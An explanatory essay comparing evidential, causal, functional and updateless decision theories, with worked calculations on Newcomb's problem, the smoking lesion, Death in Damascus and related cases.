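# Functional and updateless decision theories on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

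## What are the two problems, and why do the standard theories disagree about them?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts when she is uncertain of their outcomes. Most decision theorists start from the idea that she should choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome, meaning how much she wants it, by its probability, and adds up the results. The two standard theories disagree about which probabilities she should use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it, while under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility.

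EDT and CDT agree about ordinary choices but give different answers in two thought experiments, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Many people want to side with EDT in Newcomb's problem and with CDT in the smoking lesion, although the two problems look alike in form. Defenders of two newer theories, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), claim that their theories justify that pair of answers. An agent's reasoning computes a mathematical function from her beliefs, goals and observations to an act. If she follows FDT, she chooses the output of this decision function that gives the best expected result. An agent who follows UDT chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. She picks the policy that is best by her prior probabilities and keeps to it whatever she observes.

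### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick first published the problem in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). He imagined a being and supposed that you have enormous confidence in its power to predict your choices. It has often predicted your choices correctly, never wrongly as far as you know, and has done the same for many people like you. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that introduced FDT, describes a predictor that has been right 99% of the time.

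The agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has since left. The agent may now take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Dollars stand for utility throughout.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
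|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each choice has a short, persuasive argument for it. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, traced the split to two kinds of conditional sentence. One-boxers, he wrote, find it decisive that if they take one box they will be millionaires, and if they take both they will not. Two-boxers rely on the counterfactual that leaving box A behind would cost them $1,000, whatever box B holds. An agent can accept both conditionals, so she needs a reason to act on one rather than the other.

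### The smoking lesion

Writers usually credit the smoking lesion to the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980), though the idea circulated under other names. The 1983 doctoral dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" beside Newcomb's problem as a well-known counterexample to evidential theories.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, an agent is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smokers get an invariably fatal lung cancer more often than other people, but in this imaginary world smoking does not cause the cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of the time it also gives them the cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her whether or not she dies soon, and avoiding death from cancer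 is worth $1,000,000.

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each number in the table matches the corresponding number in Newcomb's problem. Yet the usual verdict here is that she should smoke, because refraining would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her from cancer.

### How an EDT agent calculates

EDT uses conditional probability. The conditional probability of an outcome o given an act a, written P(o | a), is the probability of o once one takes it as given that the agent does a. With U(o) for the utility of the outcome, the rule is:

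EDT: choose the act a with the highest value of Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sign Σ means "add up over all possible outcomes". In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so the probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

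The EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the value of one-boxing in their EDT calculation. This is a slip, and they give the correct $990,000 when they work the same sum for FDT.)

The predictor need not be nearly this accurate. Let R be her accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that one-boxing is worth more once R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Lewis states the condition more generally. The million must be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million.

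Nozick expected opinion to shift long before that point, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. At 60%, the expected payoffs under EDT are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two, so anyone who would take both is already departing from EDT. Neal, also a two-boxer, thinks many people would still take one box.

These calculations assume that the 99% figure holds for this agent, given everything she knows about herself. Neal gives the example of a game-show contestant from an earlier paper, a graduate student in philosophy. The predictor asked her only whether she was one, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so even an EDT agent in her position would take the $1,000.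 EDT and CDT conflict only if the agent's choice gives her new evidence about the prediction. The tickle defence is the analogous argument that an agent who knows her own desires gains no further evidence about the lesion from her act.

### How a CDT agent calculates

The lesion is a common cause: it produces two things, smoking and cancer, and so makes them correlated though neither causes the other. Statisticians know the pattern as confounding, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the smoking lesion as a standard example of it. A causal graph shows such a structure as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the lesion the main arrows are:

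Lesion → Smoking

Lesion → Cancer

Sjölander adds an arrow from smoking to cancer so that his model also covers worlds in which smoking does some harm. The usual version of the problem has no such arrow.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable in the graph to a chosen value and changes only what lies downstream of it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the procedure. To intervene on smoking, one removes whatever normally determines whether the person smokes, including the arrow from the lesion, then fixes smoking at "yes" or "no" and recalculates everything that smoking affects. The lesion lies upstream, so its probability does not change, and neither does the probability of cancer.

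Sjölander's definitions make the contrast with conditional probability concrete. Suppose one compares the average utility of people who do smoke with that of people who do not. The comparison mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of the lesion, because more of the smokers have the lesion. Now suppose instead that one compares a scenario in which everybody smokes with a scenario in which nobody does. The same people have the lesion in both, and any difference in utility comes from smoking alone. EDT ranks acts by the former comparison and CDT by the latter:

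CDT: choose the act a with the highest value of Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Causal decision theorists can reach their verdicts without graphs. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978, Gibbard and Harper (1981) have the agent consider what would happen if she performed each act. All that matters for Newcomb's problem is that her act does not causally influence the prediction.

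In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition plays the part of the lesion. It leads both to her act and, by way of the prediction, to the contents of box B. No arrow runs from the act to the box. Write p for the probability that box B is full. An intervention on the act leaves p alone:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

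A CDT agent values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. If she understands her own reasoning, she will expect the predictor to have foreseen it, so she will think the box is probably empty. If she puts p at 0.01, she values two-boxing at $11,000, as an EDT agent does. They disagree only about one-boxing, which the EDT agent values at $990,000 and the CDT agent at $10,000.

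### The dominance argument

Two-boxers often argue without using probabilities. One act dominates another if, with the rest of the world held fixed, it is sometimes better and never worse. In the first table above, two-boxing (the lower row) yields $1,000 more than one-boxing in both columns, so it dominates. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) illustrates this with an onlooker who can see into both boxes. You know she wants you to take both, whether or not the million is there.

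Dominance reasoning is only safe when the acts do not influence the states of the world. Consider a driver deciding whether to pay a guard to watch her car. Whether or not the car is stolen, she would rather have kept her money, so by dominance she should not pay. But this argument fails if paying the guard makes theft less likely. Everyone accepts that some such restriction is needed, but EDT and CDT differ on what kind of independence it should require. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the two theories can share a single formula for expected utility, which yields EDT if the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts and CDT if they must be causally independent of them.

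"Box B is full" is causally independent of the agent's choice but not probabilistically independent of it. An evidential theorist can divide up the possibilities differently, into "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong". These have the same probabilities whichever act the agent chooses:

| | Predictor was right (99%) | Predictor was wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
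| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row dominates, and the 99% column makes one-boxing the better choice. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance cannot decide neutrally between the theories, because each way of supposing that one had acted differently has its own notion of dominance. If one compares acts by conditional expectation, for example, refraining "dominates" smoking. Their argument does remove dominance as an independent proof that CDT is right, but a two-boxer can still hold that the causal way of supposing is correct, and the smoking lesion is her best evidence for that.

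### One table under two sets of names

Gibbard and Harper observed that the two problems share a structure. Yudkowsky and Soares spell out the correspondence by renaming the variables of a single probability model:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Predisposition to take both boxes | Lesion |
| Predisposition to take one box | No lesion |
| Prediction of two-boxing | Cancer |
| Prediction of one-boxing | No cancer |
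| Box B empty | Death |
| Box B full | Survival |
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |
| Taking one box | Refraining |

An EDT agent uses only the probabilities and the utilities, and renaming changes neither. Refraining is worth $990,000 to her and smoking $11,000, so she refrains, for the same reason that she takes one box. Lewis called this kind of policy "managing the news", because the agent acts to get good news about something she can't control. Renaming also leaves the CDT agent's graph unchanged. Smoking is worth $1,000 more to her than refraining, whatever the probability of cancer, so she smokes, just as she takes both boxes.

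The renamed model is stricter than the story, since it makes smoking a perfect sign of the lesion, but an EDT agent would refrain even if the sign were much weaker. Cancer is 98 percentage points more likely with the lesion than without it, and $1,000,000 is at stake against $1,000 for the pleasure of smoking. The agent therefore refrains if the lesion is just over a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among non-smokers.

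According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper concluded from the parallel that a rational agent cannot consistently both one-box and smoke. She must either two-box and smoke, as CDT directs, or one-box and refrain, as EDT directs. In both problems, a process that her act does not affect settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. If the thousand is worth taking in one case, it seems to be worth taking in the other. Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce (1999) accept this and argue that, since refraining is plainly irrational, one-boxing is irrational too, however much the predictor pays for it.

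The inference is only as good as the parallel, and a causal decision theorist should find some of the evidence against the parallel hard to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares take this evidence from a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2010. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the predictor made her prediction, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. The agent would turn down a binding commitment never to smoke, even if it took effect before any cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her chances of survival. By her own causal standards, the two problems differ in a way that the shared table leaves out. This shows that one can treat the two cases differently without simple inconsistency, though it does not prove that the agent should take one box once the prediction has been made.

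Philosophers were looking for a theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking well before FDT. In *Objective chance, indicative conditionals and decision theory*, Vinci (1988) proposed one that agrees with the causal approach in common-cause cases and still recommends one box, so that an agent can be "smart and rich and keep on smoking". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the two problems differ because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. An agent could get both answers by following EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion, but she would need a reason for switching. The question is whether a single rule, applied in the same way to both problems, can tell her to take one box and to smoke.

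## What does it mean to choose the output of a function?

FDT rests on an idea about computation that applies well beyond boxes and predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it with a pair of calculators.

### Two calculators and one sum

Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both working out 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them, so neither causes the other's answer. Yet anyone who sees 7336 on the Paris screen can be nearly sure that the Tokyo screen shows it too, barring a fault such as a cosmic ray upsetting one of the circuits, because both answers depend on what 6288 and 1048 add up to. Now suppose both calculators have pink cases by coincidence. If the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

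Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argued that a shared history, such as coming from the same factory, is not enough to explain why two calculators give the same answer. He imagined one calculator in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. An observer inspects both transistor by transistor but does not do the multiplication. She learns only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each an even chance.

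She already knows the full physical state of each calculator. On the usual reading of a causal graph, nothing remains that could correlate the two screens, so she should treat them like two separate coin tosses. She would then assign a 25% chance to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. A bet paying $100 on that mismatch would be worth $25 to her, but she would not pay ten cents for it. Yudkowsky concluded that her graph needs one more node, for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents her uncertainty about arithmetic, which behaves in the graph just as uncertainty about a cause would. He did not think it stands for an object that acts on the physical world.

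Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the calculators and the sum subjunctive dependence. By their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They treat causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe writes down what the Paris calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would write something different if it showed something different. She doesn't compute the sum herself, so they evidently use the term more broadly than they define it. In practice it covers anything that would have been different if the output had been different, which excludes the colour of the Tokyo calculator's case.

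In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor are like the two calculators. The agent's reasoning computes a decision function. The predictor has an accurate model of that reasoning, so she computes the same function or a very similar one.

### The rule

A CDT agent and an FDT agent both evaluate an option by intervention, but they set different variables. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act. An FDT agent sets the variable for the output of her decision function, which lies upstream of her act and of any prediction that depends on the same output. Write F for the output of her decision function, given her beliefs, goals and observations:

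FDT: choose the act a with the highest value of Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o)

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, sum this up with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They stress that the agent is still choosing an act. She asks what would follow if her algorithm produced a different output, not which algorithm it would be best to have.

FDT has more in common with CDT than with EDT, because FDT and CDT agents both ignore some correlations between their acts and the world. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you heard that a sensible person had taken the $1, you might guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 in her actual circumstances, she would have been poorer. An EDT agent considers what the choice would indicate,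 whereas CDT and FDT agents consider what would have happened if they had made it. All three theories give the same advice when the act causes everything that correlates with it, as in most everyday choices. They can disagree when something correlates with the act for another reason, as a good prediction does.

The rule may look circular, because the agent finds her output by consulting a model that contains a variable for that very output. Yudkowsky and Soares's full formula shows why it isn't:

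FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest value of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph, x for her observations, V for the utility of the outcome and E for expected value. The quotation marks, which replace underlining in the original, show that the expression inside them is only the name of a variable. A variable can have a name before anyone knows its value, so the observer of the two calculators could draw a node for 678 × 987 without knowing the product.

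To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets this variable to "one box" and traces the results. She does not need to work out first what she will choose. If she did, her decision procedure would have to run itself as one of its own steps, and she would never finish. Yudkowsky made the same point about his earlier theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 forum post. He explained that the formula assumes an output by intervention, so it does not have to call itself.

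The model must also describe a procedure that takes the model itself as an input. For this, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate representation of itself. Programmers use the same technique, known as quining, to write programs that print their own code. A separate difficulty is that a function has only one output for a given input, so whenever the agent supposes a different output, she is reasoning with a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part could not be true.

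### Newcomb's problem on FDT's graph

The FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem has two branches:

Decision function → Act → Payoff

Decision function → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

The CDT agent's graph has the same shape, with her predisposition in place of the decision function. The two agents can therefore agree about every arrow and still choose differently, because they intervene at different points. The CDT agent intervenes on the act, which has no arrow leading to the box. The FDT agent intervenes on the decision function, one step above the act.

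1. She sets the output to "one box". Her act follows from it, and the predictor foresees it with probability 0.99, so box B is full with probability 0.99. The expected payoff is $990,000, by the same sum as for EDT.
2. She sets the output to "two boxes". The predictor again foresees it with probability 0.99, so box B is full with probability 0.01. The expected payoff is $11,000.
3. She compares the two figures, and her decision function outputs "one box".

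An EDT agent can make these calculations only if she gives each act a nonzero probability beforehand. If she is already certain that she will take both boxes, she gives one-boxing probability zero and cannot calculate anything conditional on it, so she takes both. An FDT agent's prior expectations about her own choice make no difference here, because she stipulates the function's output instead of conditioning on it.

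Yudkowsky and Soares answer a common objection, that an agent who follows this reasoning knows she will take one box, so she should be 99% sure that box B is full and take the extra $1,000 too. They reply that she expects a full box only because her decision function outputs "one box". To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that it outputs "two boxes", and under that supposition the predictor probably left the box empty. She chooses by comparing what she would expect under each output. Her 99% confidence is a belief about the actual world, and she doesn't hold it fixed in either case. She also doesn't have to believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

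Yudkowsky and Soares think the two-boxer is the one supposing something odd, because she imagines a different act while holding the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a well-functioning calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 even though the sum is still 7336. The comparison is exact only for a perfect predictor. A predictor who is wrong 1% of the time occasionally leaves a million dollars for a two-boxer, and the FDT agent gives that case a 1% weight.

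Their answer shows that the FDT agent is not contradicting herself, but a two-boxer can still reject the supposition she uses. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose the box is empty. Schwarz argues that, by the normal rules of English, you would get nothing if you were to take only that box. He advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to speak only of what would happen if FDT gave a different output. This change removes the conflict with ordinary English, but FDT's defenders still have to explain why an agent should care about that supposition rather than the ordinary one.

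An accurate prediction alone is not enough to make an FDT agent take one box. Levinstein and Soares describe a blue-eyed agent who knows that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor uses only eye colour. If she follows FDT, she takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on the output of her decision function. An EDT agent who knew her eye colour would do the same, since her choice would give her no new evidence about the prediction. But if she did not know it, and most people with other eye colours took one box, she would take one box because doing so would be evidence that her eyes were not blue, while an FDT agent would still take both.

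In Yudkowsky's 2010 account, the predictor's computation has to give the same output as the agent's but need not copy her reasoning exactly, and she may be unsure whether the outputs match. Let q be the agent's probability that the prediction depends on her output. Suppose that the prediction has the usual 99% accuracy if it does, and that otherwise her output makes no difference to what is in the opaque box. One-boxing is then worth q × $980,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so at these stakes she should take one box if q is above roughly 0.001.

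### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Lewis showed in 1979 that a version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
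|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that her choice has no effect on her twin's and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. She defects, her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent considers each possible output of her decision function. Because her twin computes the same function, both cooperate if the output is "cooperate", and she gets $1,000,000. If the output is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, but her reason is that cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too.

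This case resembles the calculators more closely than Newcomb's problem does, because nobody has to predict anything. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the reasoning to groups. Suppose ten agents may each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, each expects the others to stay home and stays home too. A member of a group of FDT agents votes, purely out of self-interest, because she knows that the others are reasoning as she is.

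In both examples, the agents reason alike by stipulation. Real people reason similarly at best, and Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT still needs a theory of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

### Death in Damascus

In a story that Gibbard and Harper popularized among decision theorists, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a choice. Death predicts everyone's movements perfectly and writes them in an appointment book. The agent survives if she is not at the place written in the book, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Fleeing to Aleppo costs her $1,000.

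The FDT agent knows that the book depends on the output of her decision function. If the output is "stay", the book lists Damascus and she dies there. If it is "flee", the book lists Aleppo and she dies there after paying $1,000 for the journey. So she stays and saves the $1,000.

A CDT agent finds the choice much harder. Death has already written in his book, so she treats his location as independent of her act. But her opinion about where he will be depends on what she expects to do. Let p be her probability that she will stay. As Death is a perfect predictor, p is also her probability that he will be in Damascus. She values her options as follows:

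Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Flee: p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she expects to stay, fleeing looks better, and if she expects to flee, staying looks better.

In 2012, Joyce proposed settling such cases by having the agent treat the result of her own calculation as evidence about what she will do. Levinstein and Soares work through an example in which survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. An agent who begins 90% confident that she will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. Because she knows that she tends to choose the option she values more, she becomes more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. She recalculates with the new probabilities until they stop changing, which happens when both options have the same value. If p is her probability of staying, then with the original stakes (1 − p) × $1,000,000 equals p × $1,000,000 − $1,000 when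 p = 1,001,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5005. The smaller stakes give the same result.

The agent therefore settles on a 50.05% probability of staying. Joyce holds that she may then either stay or leave. If she can randomise, she will use a mental coin weighted 50.05% towards staying, but Death can predict how that coin lands too. She dies in either city, and 49.95% of the time she also pays for the journey.

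Arif Ahmed devised a harder case for CDT in 2014. Survival is worth $1,000, fleeing is now free, and someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so letting it decide whether she stays or flees gives her an even chance of survival. Without it, she is certain to die. A CDT agent following Joyce's procedure turns the coin down. She values it at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, but she always values at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more, because she treats Death's location as fixed. EDT and FDT agents buy the coin. Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it.

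They devised another case, Death on Olympus, as a counterexample to every standard version of CDT. The agent can go to Aleppo for free, stay in Damascus, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she can talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
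| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is the worst option in every column, so a CDT agent won't do it. But Death will be wherever she goes. An FDT agent compares $0 in either city with $500 on the mountain, so she climbs. Levinstein and Soares think the right answers in their cases are clearer than in Newcomb's problem. That is plausible for the random coin, but Death on Olympus is less persuasive against a committed two-boxer. As in Newcomb's problem, the dominated act leaves the agent with more money when the prediction is reliable, and someone willing to forgo the million there can also forgo the $500 here.

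### From dispositions to decision functions

Several philosophers considered more than the single act but did not base their theories on computations. David Gauthier argued in "Assure and Threaten" (1994) that an agent can have reason to keep an assurance because giving and keeping it serves her better than giving none, even if she would gain by breaking it once the other person has done their part. Justin Fisher, whom Yudkowsky and Soares do not cite, developed Gauthier's approach into a "disposition-based decision theory", which assesses a choice by the disposition that produces it. In "Binding and its Consequences" (2010), Christopher Meacham proposed that agents should choose as they would earlier have bound themselves to choose, which is close to choosing a policy.

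Others worked on the link between the choice and the prediction. Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that an act can be a means to something it does not cause, and he devised a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. His argument uses what Levinstein and Soares call a "very non-standard" version of CDT.

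Yudkowsky put the computation itself into the graph and identified the agent's decision with the computation's output. He called the result timeless decision theory (TDT). Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum Less Wrong, asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and a record of everything it has sensed, and it must choose an output. Updateless decision theory (UDT) developed from this proposal. In his own post later that year, Yudkowsky summarized TDT in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". His long 2010 paper argued for the theory using the calculators and Newcomb's problem, but left the formal algorithm for later.

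*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) singled out two recent insights for future work: choosing policies instead of acts, and reasoning about what would follow if a computation had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published the TDT paper under an earlier name. Their companion paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discussed one formal approach based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs.

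Levinstein and Soares introduced the name "functional decision theory" in an early version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced that March. The abstract of that version said the paper would present a case in which the best act is causally dominated, as climbing is in Death on Olympus. Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper of the same year added the general definition of subjunctive dependence and the formula, which let a reader compare EDT, CDT and FDT as three ways of supposing that one acts differently. According to Schwarz, a philosophy journal rejected this longer paper after he had recommended major revisions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Causal decision theorists already used sets of hypotheses about what would result from each option. The published paper states FDT in the same terms, but its hypotheses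 are about what would result from each output of the agent's algorithm.

### Where the graph comes from

An FDT agent needs a graph of what depends on her output to use the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this graph as an input to the theory, like the agent's probabilities. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether Pearl's framework could accommodate one, and they call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

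Yudkowsky had acknowledged similar gaps in his 2009 post. For example, he did not know how to draw the graph for computations whose correlation is uncertain, or for a computation that reasons about another without simulating it. He still considered TDT an improvement, because causal decision theorists also took their counterfactuals as given. This is a fair reply to philosophers who leave causal structure unexplained, but a weaker one to a CDT agent who can use Pearl's methods.

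A case from the philosopher Andy Egan (2007) shows how much can depend on the graph. An agent can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she very much wants to live. Levinstein and Soares admit that an FDT agent could model this in several ways, but they prefer to say that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to act in certain ways. Whether she is a psychopath then depends on the output of her decision function, and she should not press. On another model, psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and sometimes controls her acts directly. Her output then doesn't affect whether she is a psychopath, and by the same formula she should press if she initially thought it unlikely enough that she was one. Egan's story fits both graphs. Levinstein and Soares allow an agent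 who is unsure of the graph to average over the candidates, but she then needs a probability for each.

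## What changes when an agent chooses a policy before looking at the evidence?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing that bears on what is in the opaque box. An EDT or CDT agent who could see inside would revise her probabilities based on what she saw and then choose. A UDT agent would use the observation only to find out which part of her policy applies.

### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai called the decision algorithm S, its input X and its output Y. He represented the world as a program, or as a list of candidate programs if the agent doesn't know which one describes her universe. Some of these programs run S as a subroutine, and others contain a different routine that always gives the same output as S. To assess an output Y, S works out how each program would run if S returned Y on input X. As with the two calculators, the output matters wherever something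 computes the same function.

The agent usually can't be certain how the programs would run, so Dai gave the algorithm a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that supplies probabilities. He did not explain how it would work. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out exactly. Let h be a complete history of how all the programs run and U(h) its utility. M(X, Y, h) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that h would occur if the algorithm returned Y on input X:

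UDT, first version: on input X, return the output Y with the highest value of Σ M(X, Y, h) × U(h)

A Bayesian agent who receives X gives probability zero to every world that conflicts with X and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Dai's algorithm skips this update and keeps the conflicting worlds in the sum. Often this makes no difference, because a world in which nothing depends on what S returns for X adds the same amount to the value of every output, so the algorithm can ignore it.

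Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must give a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher for more accurate probabilities. Its average score over all possible orders of draws is highest if it gives the proportion of red balls among those that remain, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. The algorithm finds the best output for each possible record of past draws, and these outputs match the probabilities a Bayesian would reach by updating on each draw.

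### Two copies with one choice each

Dai later found a problem that this version could not reliably solve. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 considers what would follow if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, which might be a different letter. If she thinks copy 2 would choose the same letter as she does, she gets nothing whether she chooses A or B. If she thinks copy 2 would choose the other letter, she gets $10 whichever she chooses. Either way she is indifferent, so she may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

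Dai's solution was to compare whole policies before considering the input. There are four:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 1, A on 2 | A | A | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |
| B on 1, B on 2 | B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best. Because both copies run the same procedure, they break the tie in the same way and settle on the same policy. Each copy then looks up what the policy assigns to her own number. This revised theory, which Dai named UDT1.1, is the one people now usually mean by UDT. In McAllister's notation, with π for a policy and M(π, h) for the prior probability that history h would occur if the algorithm implemented π, the rule is:

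UDT: choose the policy π with the highest value of Σ M(π, h) × U(h), then do whatever π assigns to the input that arrives

No observation appears in the sum, so the agent could finish the whole calculation before seeing anything.

The first version can succeed here if a designer gives it a mathematical intuition according to which A succeeds on input 1 and B succeeds on input 2. The copies would then coordinate, but the designer would already have chosen the policy for them. The revised version finds the policy by itself, provided that the copies share their code and goals. Two strangers are not guaranteed to coordinate. If one settles on "A on 1, B on 2" and the other on "B on 1, A on 2", both may choose A.

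### Two ideas in one theory

UDT combines two ideas that an agent could accept separately: counting every place where her decision function is computed, including inside a predictor's head, and not updating on observations. If she accepted only the first, she would update and then consider the possible outputs of her decision function. She would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but both if she could see the million. If she accepted only the second, she would consider only what she could cause by adopting a policy. She would then take both boxes whether or not she could see inside, because she can't cause a change in a prediction already made.

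Declining to update often changes nothing, as the urn example shows. A policy's expected utility is a sum with one part for each possible observation. If the act a policy assigns to an observation affects only what happens after that observation, the agent can maximise each part separately. Updating divides each part by the probability of its observation, so the same act remains best. The two methods can disagree only if what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens after another, or affects which observation she makes, and predictors create this kind of dependence.

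According to Soares and Fallenstein, agents who select policies do better than agents who update whenever the two methods disagree. An agent who selects policies can always imitate one who updates, because "after each observation, do what updating recommends" is itself a policy, but an updating agent cannot always imitate her. The argument is sound, but its standard of success is prior optimality, which judges a choice by its expected utility before the agent's observations are taken into account. Someone who wants the best result given everything she now knows is using a different standard, by which the best policy can recommend a mistake.

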